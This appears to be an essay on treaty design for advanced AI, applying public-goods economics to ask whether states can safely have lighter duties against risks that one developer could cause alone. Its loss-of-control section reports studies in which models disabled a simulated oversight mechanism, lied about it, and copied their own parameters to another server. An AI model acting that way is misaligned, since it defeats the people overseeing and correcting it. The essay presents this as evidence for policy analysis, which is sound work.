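# Differentiated obligations for weakest-link and single-actor risks from advanced AI

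## Public goods, differentiated duties and the question for AI

Treaties often give different states different duties. Under a climate agreement, a rich industrial state may have to cut its emissions deeply by a fixed date, while a poor one may have to make smaller cuts, make them later or only submit a report. International lawyers use the term "differentiated obligation" for a treaty duty whose content, timing or strictness varies between groups of states. Governments and researchers now discuss agreements on advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Differentiated obligations are an obvious candidate for these agreements, but whether they would work depends on how the harm comes about.

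If a small, poor state joins a climate treaty and cuts its emissions less than its neighbours do, the planet warms very slightly more than it otherwise would. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice cited figures showing that developed countries emitted 57 per cent of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries together emitted 0.4 per cent. Other states can make up for a shortfall of that size by cutting a little more themselves.

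Now suppose the same state joins an AI treaty, again with lighter duties, and one company there trains a system that escapes the company's control and does damage everywhere. Every other state has supervised its own developers strictly, but this does nothing to reduce the damage, and no extra care in Washington or Beijing would have made up for the lapse. This is a single-actor risk, meaning a risk of harm to everyone that any one developer or state could cause alone, whatever the others do.

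The company is hypothetical, and there are separate questions about which AI risks have this shape and how many states could host such a developer. But if some risks do, can the treaty give any state a lighter version of its core duty, the central requirement to prevent the harm? Or can it treat states differently only in what they pay, what help they receive and their access to AI's benefits?

### Global public goods

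Economists approach this through the concept of a public good, which one person can use without leaving less for others and from which nobody can be excluded once it exists. The economist Scott Barrett gives the example of stargazing in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). When light pollution falls, everyone nearby sees more stars, including people who did nothing to reduce it. A global public good, such as a stable climate or the absence of smallpox, has both properties across all countries.

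People who can enjoy a good without paying for it have a reason to let others pay, or "free-ride" in economists' terms. Within a country, the government gets round this by taxing people and, for defence, sometimes conscripting them. There is no world government to do this to states, and they join treaties only if they choose to. Barrett concludes that international arrangements must be self-enforcing, meaning that states must find it in their own interest to join and then to comply.

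*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to AI. A company that spends money on safety bears the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, and a state that regulates its companies is in much the same position. Protection from AI's harms therefore looks like a global public good, and markets will probably supply too little of it.

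Access to an AI model is what economists call a club good, because a developer can share the model with one more country at little loss to the others but can also refuse. Blomquist and colleagues point to the Biden administration's moves in January 2025 to restrict transfers of AI technology abroad. This matters for treaty design because governments and companies can withhold models from a state that refuses to help prevent a worldwide catastrophe, even though nobody can exclude that state from the protection when others prevent it.

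### Barrett's five categories

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Barrett sorted global public goods by what their supply depends on. In 2016, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, reproduced the table from the book's 2010 edition. The table here is a shortened version.

| Category | Supply depends on | Examples | Do states need to share costs? | Is enforcement hard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
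| Single best effort | The best effort by one country or group | Asteroid defence, new knowledge, peacekeeping | Yes, when countries supply it together | Not normally |
| Weakest link | The smallest effort by any country | Disease eradication, securing nuclear materials | In some cases | Yes, unless states need only coordinate |
| Aggregate effort | The total effort of all countries | Cutting greenhouse gases, protecting the ozone layer | Yes, with industrialised countries helping developing ones | Yes |
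| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Non-use of nuclear weapons, bans on nuclear tests | No | Yes |
| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Standards for time, oil tankers and cars | No | No, but enough countries must take part |

Asteroid defence is the easy case. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary for Resources, Barrett imagines the world learning that an asteroid will strike in 25 years. One capable country would have enough reason to pay for deflecting it, even if nobody else contributed.

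Eradicating smallpox required success in every country. The last case of endemic smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, and Barrett observes that the disease would still exist if health workers had not isolated that patient and vaccinated the people around him. Somalia's government fell in 1991. Barrett doubts that a later campaign could have succeeded, because global eradication would have depended on a country with no functioning state.

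Emissions lie between these extremes. At the time of Barrett's commentary, even the United States and China were each responsible for no more than a quarter of the problem, so neither could solve it alone. Anomaly (2009) remarked in a review of *Why Cooperate?* that Monaco and Montenegro emit too little to matter much whatever they do.

States mostly provide coordination goods without enforcement by a treaty body. Sweden, for example, switched to driving on the right in 1967 because its neighbours already did.

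According to Barrett's table, states need to cooperate on aggregate-effort goods to decide which individual actions will add up to the outcome they want, and on weakest-link goods to establish "universal minimum standards". Some states can therefore have lighter duties for an aggregate-effort good, because unequal shares can still add up to the total, but every state must meet the minimum for a weakest-link good, though some may owe more.

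Mutual restraint fits less neatly beside the other categories because it describes what states do and leaves open how their efforts combine. In the 2006 chapter, Barrett described only three ways in which efforts combine (the sum, the smallest and the largest) and used the ozone layer as an example of both a sum and mutual restraint. If every state but one stops testing nuclear weapons, the world still gets most of the benefit of fewer tests, but if every state but one stops its developers from training a catastrophic AI system, the world may get no benefit.

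The "no" under cost sharing for mutual restraint is also doubtful for AI. A government can refrain from an action of its own without spending money, but it needs money and scarce technical staff to find out what private companies are doing in its territory and to stop them.

Anomaly raised a different doubt about this part of the book, in which Barrett counts some bans on biotechnology research as global public goods. Anomaly replied that people disagree about whether such bans benefit them at all. This objection has little force against an agreement to prevent a catastrophe that would strike every country, but it would apply to an AI treaty that also covered contested matters of culture or speech.

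The idea underneath the categories is older than Barrett's book. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, took the usual assumption that a public good equals the sum of what people contribute, and compared it with cases where the smallest or the largest contribution sets the level. Hirshleifer showed that voluntary contributions fall less far short of the ideal when the smallest one decides, and further short when the largest does. Somebody responsible for one link of a chain gains little by skimping on it, since the whole chain then fails. (Barrett's confidence about asteroids survives this result because one country's own gain there exceeds the entire cost.)

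The good news about weakest links is less certain for states. Barrett notes that some poor countries lacked the means to eliminate smallpox, even though they stood to gain from doing so. Other countries may have the means but too little incentive to act. Barrett treats defence against bioterrorism as a weakest-link good, since a pathogen released anywhere endangers everyone, and points out that each country gets only a fraction of the worldwide benefit of its own precautions. It also cannot rely on other countries to take precautions. Countries are therefore likely to underspend on prevention and put more into limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. A government that hosts a profitable AI company has similar incentives.

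The phrase "single actor" can describe one actor causing either a benefit or a disaster, although "single-actor risk" refers only to the disaster. A laboratory that discovered and published a reliable way to control advanced AI would supply a good for everybody. AI Impacts classes that technical problem as single best effort, together with asteroid defence. A laboratory that trained an uncontrollable system would spoil safety for everybody, which is the weakest-link pattern. The two cases have opposite implications for a treaty. Most states could owe nothing towards the discovery and still benefit from it, whereas a single exempt state might be enough to cause the disaster.

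The same ambiguity affects calls for coalitions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers worldwide agree, concludes that coalitions are often better placed than individual companies or countries to address AI risks. A coalition of a few capable states could well finance the discovery, but to prevent the disaster it would have to include or constrain every state where the careless laboratory might set up.

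### Common but differentiated responsibilities

The usual legal basis for unequal duties is the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. All states share responsibility for a problem, but their duties differ according to how much they contributed to it and how much they can do about it. The International Court of Justice says the principle reflects a need to distribute the burdens of climate action equitably, given states' historical and current emissions, capabilities and national circumstances. The court regards it as one expression of equity. Judges use it to interpret treaties and determine customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally, but it creates no new obligations by itself.

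The international lawyer Lavanya Rajamani (2013), in *Differential Treatment in International Environmental Law*, adds a practical reason for unequal duties. States join a treaty more readily when its duties suit their means, though favouring some states can also deter others. She also argues that differentiation, as a means to an end, should stop where it begins to detract from the treaty's object and purpose.

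A lighter duty for a tiny emitter easily passes that test, but a lighter core duty for a state that could host a catastrophic developer probably fails it, because the exemption covers the event the treaty exists to prevent. The argument from participation still matters, because a state outside the treaty owes nothing under it, and a partial duty that a government accepts may prevent more harm than a full duty that it rejects. Rajamani also concedes that lawyers can read a treaty's purpose broadly or narrowly. If an AI treaty aimed to spread the benefits of AI as well as to prevent disaster, its poorer members would have a stronger case for special treatment, at least on the provisions about benefits.

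For AI, duties based on contribution and capability would fall first on the few states where the leading developers work. Blomquist and colleagues insist that shared responsibility must not dilute the accountability of those states and companies. That is a good reason to ask more of them, but it does not establish that everyone else can safely do less.

### Where treaty duties can differ

A treaty can give states unequal duties in some of its parts and equal duties in others. *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (Rajamani, 2015) surveys the forms that differentiation takes in climate and other environmental agreements. These forms appear in five parts of a treaty.

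- The core duty. States can owe different amounts or kinds of prevention, or some can owe a binding duty where others make a voluntary pledge. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets for developed countries alone, which Rajamani calls unique among multilateral environmental agreements. Even environmental negotiators, in other words, have seldom varied the core duty so starkly.
- Its timing. Every state ends up with the same duty, but some start later or measure their progress from a later base year. For a single-actor risk, a grace period amounts to an exemption with an end date.
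- Reporting and inspection. Some states may report less often, use simpler methods or face a milder response when they fall short. Under the Paris Agreement, according to C2ES's *Climate Trade and Equity* (2026), a brief from an American climate policy institute, developing countries that use such flexibility must name the capacity they lack and give a timeframe for improving it. Lighter reporting leaves the core duty whole on paper, but other governments may then take longer to notice a breach.
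- Payment. Negotiators can list the states that must contribute money, or leave it to those "in a position to do so".
- Help and benefits. Some states can receive money, technology or training that others do not. The Paris Agreement gives special consideration to small island states and the least developed countries in finance and capacity building. In an AI treaty the help could include access to models and computing power.

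States' duties can also differ when the wording is the same for all. Rajamani cites phrases such as "to the extent feasible", which require more of a capable state than of a weak one. A capability threshold, a measurable level of computing power or model ability above which a duty applies, has a similar effect but leaves less room for argument. Every state accepts the same rule, but a state has little to do until it has a developer above the threshold.

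Negotiators can also link the places to each other. Rajamani's survey includes conditional commitments, which a state takes on only once it has received assistance or some other condition holds. In a climate treaty, such a clause allows some extra emissions while the state waits, but in a treaty against a single-actor risk, it would leave the state's developers outside the core duty for as long as the donors delayed.

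## How lighter duties change the outcome under each type of public good

Hirshleifer explained the weakest-link good with a story about Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island threatened by a rising sea. In Brooks's retelling, in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, each islander builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. Water that gets over the lowest dike floods the whole island, so the height of that dike determines how well everyone is protected.

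Write g₁ for the effort of one state, g₂ for the effort of another and so on, and G for the level of the good that they all get. Aggregate-effort, weakest-link and single-best-effort goods then have these formulas:

- Sum: G = g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ
- Minimum: G = min(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)
- Maximum: G = max(g₁, g₂, …, gₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian illustrates each type with a city's defences. The city may have one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined labour, one wall of uneven height that fails at its lowest point, or several walls of which only the highest matters.

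### Ten states under the three rules

Suppose ten states supply an aggregate-effort good. Seven large states together contribute 94 units, and three small ones contribute 2 units each. If a treaty exempts the small states, the total falls from 100 to 94. The large states can restore it by each contributing about 6.4 per cent more (100/94 ≈ 1.064), though they may resent the extra work.

Suppose that all ten states start at an effort level of 10 and the treaty lets one of them drop to 2. With a weakest-link good, everyone's protection would drop to 2 and stay there however much the other nine increased their efforts. With an aggregate-effort good, the same reduction would take the total from 100 to 92, and the other nine could make up the loss by going from 10 to about 10.9 each. With a single-best-effort good, the reduction would change nothing, and the treaty could exempt every state but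 the leader without lowering anyone's protection below 10.

An exemption also affects how much effort the other states want to make. In Varian's model, each party weighs its own effort against what it gains. When efforts add up, a party that cares enough about the good will fill the gap that a laggard leaves. Under the minimum rule, each party does best to match the laggard, because effort above the lowest level adds no protection. The nine states at 10 would therefore have a reason to drop to 2, since each would save eight units of effort without losing any protection.

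### Duties when costs differ

The same work rarely costs the same everywhere. Suppose a unit of effort costs 1 in a state with plenty of trained inspectors and 4 in a state with very few. If the two states need 20 units in total, doing 10 units each costs 10 + 40 = 50, but the low-cost state could do all the work for 20. Varian shows that this holds generally for the sum if the cost per unit is constant, so the party with the lowest cost should do everything. In practice, costs usually rise as the easy measures run out. Several states should then contribute, each until its last unit costs the same as everyone else's, but their duties will still differ, perhaps by a lot.

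Under the minimum rule, the level reaches 10 only if both states do at least 10, which costs at least 50. If the high-cost state does 8 and the low-cost state does 12, the total cost falls to 44, but the level falls to 8. Two equal efforts of 8 would have reached that level for 40. The extra 4 pays for the low-cost state's effort above 8, which doesn't raise the level.

Varian's formula for the best common level follows the same logic. Let P(x) be the probability that the system works when both parties make effort x, v₁ and v₂ what the parties gain if it works, and c₁ and c₂ their costs per unit. Society does best by maximising P(x)(v₁ + v₂) − (c₁ + c₂)x, and the condition for this is

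P′(x)(v₁ + v₂) = c₁ + c₂

where P′(x) is the increase in the probability from one more unit of effort by both. The parties should raise their efforts together until a further step would cost the two of them more than it gained them.

A high-cost party increases the right-hand side of the equation and so lowers the best level of effort for everyone. This may justify a less ambitious treaty, but not one in which only the high-cost party does less. Even when effort is equal, the state with few inspectors has to spend four times as much to meet the same duty. Whether other states should pay part of its bill is a separate question.

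Without coordination, the level under the minimum rule can't rise above what suits the party with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost. Varian finds that when costs vary, adding parties makes a system more reliable under the sum rule but less reliable under the minimum rule, because a larger group is more likely to include both a party with very low costs and one with very high costs. Leaving the high-cost state out of the treaty doesn't solve the problem, because the island's protection still depends on that state's dike.

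Varian also asks which legal rule would lead to the best level of effort. Under the minimum rule, a standard of due care does, but strict liability, which makes a party pay for a failure however careful it was, does not generally do so. With a due care standard, only a party that falls short of it pays for the others' losses if the system fails. The standard can be the same for everyone, and it gives the parties one level to aim at where many levels would otherwise be stable. A treaty against a worldwide catastrophe could borrow the common standard, but probably not the compensation, since hardly any state could pay for such a disaster.

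### Between the sum and the minimum

Brooks objects that Anarchia is not an example of a weakest-link good, because an islander worried about a neighbour's low dike can build a wall between their properties. If two people split a square island evenly, each has a coast twice as long as one side of the square, and one more side-length of inner wall would protect the careful owner completely. Brooks finds similar problems with other textbook examples, such as economists' claim that Atlantic convoys in the Second World War went at the speed of the slowest ship. A convoy would leave behind a ship with engine trouble, and the Queen Mary was fast enough to make most of the crossing without an escort.

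This seems right about dikes. How far it applies to AI depends on whether a state can build the equivalent of an inner wall. A stockpile of vaccines is a partial wall against an engineered pathogen. No wall protects against a disaster that strikes everyone whatever they do, so in that case a single exemption remains as dangerous as the minimum rule implies. Partial walls would also divide states by wealth, because a poor state that could not afford one would be more exposed to its neighbour's lighter duty than a rich state would. Cooperation would still be cheaper. Brooks counts five side-lengths of dike if the careful islander builds first and the other uses the inner wall, but only four if the two agree to protect the coast together.

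Some goods lie between the sum and the strict minimum. Economists call a good "weaker-link" when low efforts count for more than high ones but high ones still count for something. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, use a formula that covers the whole range. For ten states with equal weights it is

G = [(g₁^ρ + g₂^ρ + … + g₁₀^ρ) / 10]^(1/ρ)

ρ reflects how well one state's effort can replace another's. When ρ is 1, G is the average effort, which behaves like the sum. As ρ becomes more negative, G approaches the minimum effort.

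The formula also implies how much duties should differ. If each state's unit cost is constant, the total cost of reaching a given G is lowest when each state's effort is proportional to its unit cost raised to the power −1/(1 − ρ). The table applies this to ten states that start at 10 each. Its last column compares a high-cost state with one whose unit cost is a quarter as large.

| Rule | Level after one state drops from 10 to 2 | Effort the other nine need to restore 10 | Efficient effort for the high-cost state |
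|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (as an average) | 9.2 | 10.9 each | None |
| Weaker link, ρ = −1 | 7.1 | 18 each | Half as much |
| Weaker link, ρ = −5 | 3.2 | Impossible | About four-fifths as much |
| Minimum | 2 | Impossible | The same |
| Maximum | 10 | No change needed | None |

With ρ at −1, a lighter duty for the high-cost state is efficient, but only within limits. The other nine can make up for a state at 2 by nearly doubling their efforts, but no amount of effort from them could make up for a state at 1. One more unit of effort from the state at 2 raises the level 25 times as much as one more unit from any of the others, so a government with money to spend on the problem might do better to spend it in the lagging state than at home.

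Cornes and Hartley also compare the outcomes when every party acts for itself. Under the strict minimum, any common level of contribution up to the one the least keen party prefers is stable, because nobody gains by moving alone. A weaker-link good has exactly one stable outcome. Hirshleifer expected people facing a strict minimum to settle on the best of the stable levels, but Cornes and Hartley find that as ρ falls and a weaker-link good approaches the strict minimum, its single stable outcome does not usually approach that best level. *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that self-enforcing arrangements for weaker-link goods can improve on what countries achieve by acting separately.

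### When each state has its own chance of causing disaster

A dike has a height, but a careless developer either causes a catastrophe or does not, and regulation changes only how likely it is. For a single-actor risk, let p₁ be the probability that a developer in one particular state causes the catastrophe in a given year, p₂ the same for another state, and so on. The world gets through the year only if every state avoids the disaster. If the risks are independent, the total risk is

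R = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

In an illustrative case, nine states each have a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe and a tenth has a 5 per cent chance, which makes the total annual risk 5.85 per cent. Halving the nine careful states' risks lowers the total to 5.43 per cent, and eliminating those risks lowers it only to 5 per cent. Halving the tenth state's risk instead lowers the total to 3.37 per cent. If no state changes its risk, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 45 per cent. It would be below 10 per cent if the tenth state were as careful as the others.

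Under a strict minimum, extra care by the nine states would achieve nothing. Here it achieves a little, because when risks are small the formula gives a result close to the sum of the ten probabilities, which is 5.9 per cent. Cutting any state's risk by a tenth of a percentage point therefore reduces the total by about the same amount. A treaty could let one of the nine go from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent without increasing the total, provided that the tenth state came down from 5 to about 4.9 per cent.

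Some lighter duties can therefore be compatible with this arithmetic, but other states can compensate only to a limited extent because no state's risk can go below zero. Large emitters can make up for a small one, but the nine careful states have only 0.9 percentage points of risk to remove between them, so they cannot offset the tenth state's 5 points. The outcome depends on how much risk would remain in a state under the lighter duty. Its wealth, population and share of past harm affect the outcome only if they affect that risk.

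A state with p = 0 adds nothing to the total risk, so strict duties there would prevent nothing. Whether any state's p is zero depends on who can obtain the necessary chips, models and skills. The treaty itself could also raise a state's p if developers moved there because its duties were lighter.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If developers copied one another's methods, a shared flaw might cause several disasters together, and the chance of at least one would be somewhat lower than the formula gives for the same values of p. If they raced one another, haste at one company could raise p at its rivals. Racing seems more worrying, because lax rules in one state could then make developers elsewhere more dangerous.

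### Interdependent security

The probability formula treats each state's level of care as fixed. *Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2002) studies how one party's carelessness changes the incentives of the others. Its main example is airline baggage. An airline can screen the bags its own passengers check in, but a bomb may still arrive in a bag from another airline. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 travelled from Malta through Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected the bag at either airport.

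In their numerical example, an explosion costs an airline 1,000 and screening costs 185. An airline that does not screen has a 20 per cent chance of a loss from its own bags, and a rival that does not screen has a 10 per cent chance of passing a bomb to it. If the rival screens, screening saves the airline an expected 200, which is more than it costs. If the rival does not screen, screening saves only 180, because a transferred bag may destroy the aircraft anyway. Either both airlines screen, at a cost of 185 each, or neither does and each expects to lose 280.

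Exempting one airline can therefore lead both to stop screening. If the exempt airline stops, the other has an expected cost of 285 if it screens and 280 if it doesn't. A rule that binds both leaves each of them 95 better off than if neither screened. Kunreuther and Heal treat cases like this as a good reason for regulation, since each party gains from having to take precautions as long as everybody else must too.

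The incentive also depends on how far the harm can spread. A transferred bomb can destroy only one aircraft, so one of ten airlines would still pay up to 180.9 for screening even if none of its rivals screened. A computer virus can infect every machine on a network. If each unprotected machine has a probability q of infecting the others and an infection costs its victim L, the owner of the only protected machine among n expects to lose [1 − (1 − q)^(n−1)]L, by the same calculation as for the ten states' total risk. With the airline example's numbers and ten machines, the owner would pay only about 77 for protection, and this figure falls towards zero as the network grows. An AI catastrophe that reached every country would be closer to the virus case.

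For the ten states, though, this discouragement would be mild, and a smaller problem than the lost protection. A tenth state with a 5 per cent annual risk would make the other states' precautions pointless in only about one year in twenty. A government would have much reason to abandon its own safety rules only if carelessness abroad were far more dangerous or lasted for many years.

*You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) allows the parties to differ and gives conditions under which protection by some of them tips the others into protecting themselves. *Modeling interdependent risks* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2007) shows that the smallest coalition that can tip the others is also the cheapest. A treaty might then need to win over only a few states directly. But tipping works only on parties that find protection worthwhile once everyone else has it. In the two-airline example, an airline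 whose screening cost more than 200 would not screen, whatever its rival did. If the risk is a single-actor one, one such hold-out could be enough to cause the disaster.

### Laboratory experiments

Hirshleifer thought that the minimum rule helped explain why disasters bring out so much unselfish behaviour, since a community's survival may then depend on each person doing their duty. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three rules. When subjects chose in sequence, they free-rode least under the minimum and most under the maximum, as the theory predicted. When they chose simultaneously, by sealed bid, they made only partial progress towards the ideal.

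Varian's analysis suggests why the order of moves matters. Under the minimum rule, someone who goes first can expect the next person to match them, up to the level that person wants, so the first mover has no reason to start low. If everyone chooses at the same time, each person has to guess what the others will do.

Guessing what others will do gets harder as the group grows. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013), in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game*, cite Harrison and Hirshleifer for evidence from two-player games and report that groups of more than three usually do much worse. The best-known evidence comes from van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, who put undergraduates at Texas A&M University into groups of 14 to 16. In each round, students chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to each other,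 then learned the lowest choice in their group. Each student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents times their own.

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. All of them did best when everyone chose 7, and nobody could profit by choosing a lower number than the others.

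Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that 72 per cent of the students had nevertheless fallen to the lowest effort within ten rounds. The experimenters then made effort free for some of the groups, and 96 per cent of those students chose the highest effort, 7, by the fifth round, which suggests that they had understood the game. When the experimenters restored the cost, 84 per cent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds, so a recent run of full cooperation had not given them enough confidence in one another.

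In pairs, by contrast, 90 per cent of students reached the highest effort within seven rounds when they kept the same partner. Crawford found no clear trend when the experimenters changed the pairs every round.

The payoffs help to explain the effect of group size. Suppose a student thinks that each of the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then the better choice only if the chance that all of them choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, the student needs to be just over 50 per cent confident in that person. With fifteen others who choose independently, the student needs about 95.5 per cent confidence in each. By this reasoning, an AI agreement is difficult to sustain because of the number of states that could cause the harm. A hundred further members with p = 0 would give nobody a reason to doubt that care was worthwhile.

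Cartwright and colleagues tried to raise effort in groups of four by having one player choose publicly before the others. Some groups then reached high effort, but most stayed low, and leaders who volunteered did no better than randomly chosen ones. A powerful state that adopts strict rules first, hoping others will follow, may be similarly disappointed.

*When and Why?*, a survey of the experiments by Devetag and Ortmann (2006), is less gloomy. It confirms that other researchers obtained the same collapse with groups of 6 to 14, but concludes that such failures are likely to be the exception, both inside and outside the laboratory. Groups do better when the gains from full cooperation are larger, when effort costs less and when the game lasts longer. In one two-player game, allowing both players to send messages eliminated the failure.

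The experiments probably understate the prospects for treaties in two respects. Governments can talk to each other for years before they commit, and inspectors can tell them which state is falling short, whereas most of the Texas students learned only the lowest number chosen. In another respect the experiments overstate those prospects, because every student earned the most when everyone chose 7, while a government might expect to gain more from a fast and careless AI company than from a safe one.

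## Which risks from advanced AI one actor could cause alone

The harms people fear from advanced AI differ in how many actors it would take to cause them. Bengio's *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) names three catastrophic ones: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AI systems. A treaty might also have to address races between developers, slow-building social harm, and the supply of safety research and defences. The table gives the closest type for each. Some of the placings depend on how good the world's defences are, and the first placing has long been disputed.

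| Risk or good | Closest type | Could other states make up for one lax state? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of one developer's system | Single-actor risk | Only by limiting what the system can reach |
| Engineered pandemic | Single-actor risk | Partly, with DNA screening, detection and vaccines |
| Attack on software or cryptography that everyone uses | Single-actor risk until users repair the flaw | Partly, and more easily in rich states |
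| Everyday AI-assisted crime | Aggregate effort | Mostly |
| Capture of AI's benefits by one government | Mutual restraint | No, if that government has the leading system |
| Race between developers | Mutual restraint | No, if the lax state hosts a serious competitor |
| Slowly accumulating social harm | Aggregate effort | Mostly |
| Discovery of safety methods | Single best effort | Yes |
| Use of those methods by developers | Weakest link | No, if the lax state hosts a dangerous developer |

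### Two earlier attempts at sorting

In its 2016 essay, AI Impacts applied Barrett's categories to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly surpasses human abilities. AI Impacts assumed that governments would largely drive the development of such systems, which they do not do now. On that assumption, it treated the technical problem of control as a single-best-effort good and expected that, without a race, some government would make a substantial attempt to solve it.

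AI Impacts was more worried about what the successful government would do next. Its leaders might keep the benefits for their own country or their political allies, either by building favourable values into the system or by directing it themselves. Preventing this requires governments to hold back, so the essay classed the problem as one of mutual restraint. Other countries would see any state close to superintelligence as a threat, and the resulting race could lead them to neglect safety. The essay suggested a taboo like the one against using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945 even in wars where only one side had them. A treaty among the states able to build superintelligence might help create such a taboo.

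Both classifications seem right, but each leaves out a single-actor risk. A control method published by one laboratory protects the world only if every laboratory that could build a dangerous system uses it. One government could capture the benefits of advanced AI by itself, and restraint by all the others would not undo that.

Blomquist and colleagues found all three types of effort in AI safety work. Their example of aggregate effort is the joint development of standards for assessing safety, which they compare to the regulation of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They classify basic safety capabilities and monitoring as weakest-link efforts, which are needed in every jurisdiction where anyone develops or deploys AI, much as disease surveillance has to cover every country. Their examples of single-best effort are breakthroughs in robustness and in formal verification, which uses mathematics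 to prove that a program behaves as specified.

The first example is less clear than the other two. Blomquist and colleagues warn that developers may respond to standards with "regulatory flight", moving to places with lighter rules. If moving is easy, the laxest jurisdiction determines how much protection everyone gets, which is the weakest-link pattern. Enforcement efforts may therefore not add up across countries the way contributions to writing a standard do.

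Blomquist and colleagues also suggest starting locally. Nuclear safety, for instance, grew out of national regulation. The accident at Three Mile Island led to improvements within the United States, which eventually contributed to international standards. This approach is sensible for risks that first appear as small accidents. It would not work for a failure nobody could recover from, and Blomquist and colleagues expect safety measures to be much harder to add after deployment than before.

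### Loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine control and a tendency to use that ability, and people would have to deploy the system somewhere that gave it the opportunity.

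The developer largely determines the first two through how it trains the system. No other developer's caution changes them, which is the reason for treating loss of control as a single-actor risk. Other people partly control the third. Whether a system can do worldwide damage depends on the cloud computing it can rent, the payments it can make and the infrastructure it can operate, and much of that may lie outside the developer's country. At the time of the review, models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies require, which was one obstacle to their copying themselves onto new machines. A state worried about a lax neighbour can tighten such checks at home, but the checks are themselves a weakest-link defence, because tightening them in one country does not much hinder a system that needs only one careless cloud company.

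The evidence for the other two conditions comes mainly from laboratories. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some of them disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what it had been told were its own code and parameters. Bengio and colleagues conclude that systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not enough to allow loss of control, partly because they failed at long tasks.

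That conclusion rests on work published before December 2025, and the length of task that AI agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. In July 2026, OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. The incident fell far short of an irrecoverable loss of control, but it harmed a company other than the one running the models.

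People could also lose control gradually, by relying on AI for so many decisions that they can no longer do without it. No single developer would cause this, so it belongs with the aggregate-effort risks.

### Biological and cyber attack

An attacker looks for the least guarded model, so strict safeguards at nine companies do little good if a tenth offers the same help without them. One successful attacker could harm every country with a disease that spreads between people. The harm from a chemical weapon is more likely to stay near the place of release, because it does not spread from person to person.

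How much AI helps attackers is uncertain. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite controlled studies suggesting that AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, though they want larger studies to confirm this. Researchers disagree about whether AI mostly helps people who already have expertise. If it does, the number of possible attackers stays fairly small, but if it also helps novices, any state with a lax developer could end up equipping a great many people to make such weapons.

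A biological attacker also has to get past other barriers. The easiest way to create a modified pathogen is probably to order synthetic DNA, which suppliers can screen. If every supplier screened its orders well, this would partly make up for a careless AI developer. If only most of them did, screening would help much less, because the attacker could order from one of the others. Better ventilation, faster detection and broad-spectrum antiviral drugs can limit the harm after a pathogen is released, and they help the country that pays for them even when everyone else has been careless. An engineered pandemic is therefore a single-actor risk that other defences can still reduce.

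Cyberattacks vary more in how much harm one actor could cause alone. Most AI-assisted fraud and theft hurts particular victims, and the total harm depends on how many attackers there are and how well each country polices them. One lax state adds to that total, but better policing and security elsewhere can offset much of the increase. An attack on software that hospitals, banks and power companies all use is closer to the biological case.

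The AI abilities behind such attacks have grown quickly. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, an AI system working by itself found 77 per cent of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software. In November 2025 one developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the work of an intrusion. Bengio and colleagues still counted breaking encryption among the tasks that AI could not do. By July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described better attacks on two encryption-related algorithms, though neither attack affected systems in use. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI said in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would at first get its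 most powerful cybersecurity abilities. This precaution protects other countries only until another developer releases a comparable model without it.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws before attackers find them. One team's fix can serve everyone, which makes it a single-best-effort good, but each organisation then has to install it. Countries with few technical staff will probably install fixes more slowly and be more exposed in the meantime.

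### Races, slow harm and safety research

A race needs at least two competitors. Each developer or government might prefer to go slowly if the others did, but it cuts back on time-consuming safeguards because it expects the others to move quickly. One state can start a race, but only if its rivals believe it might win. Exempting a state where no serious competitor is based would not speed up a race unless developers moved there to take advantage of the exemption.

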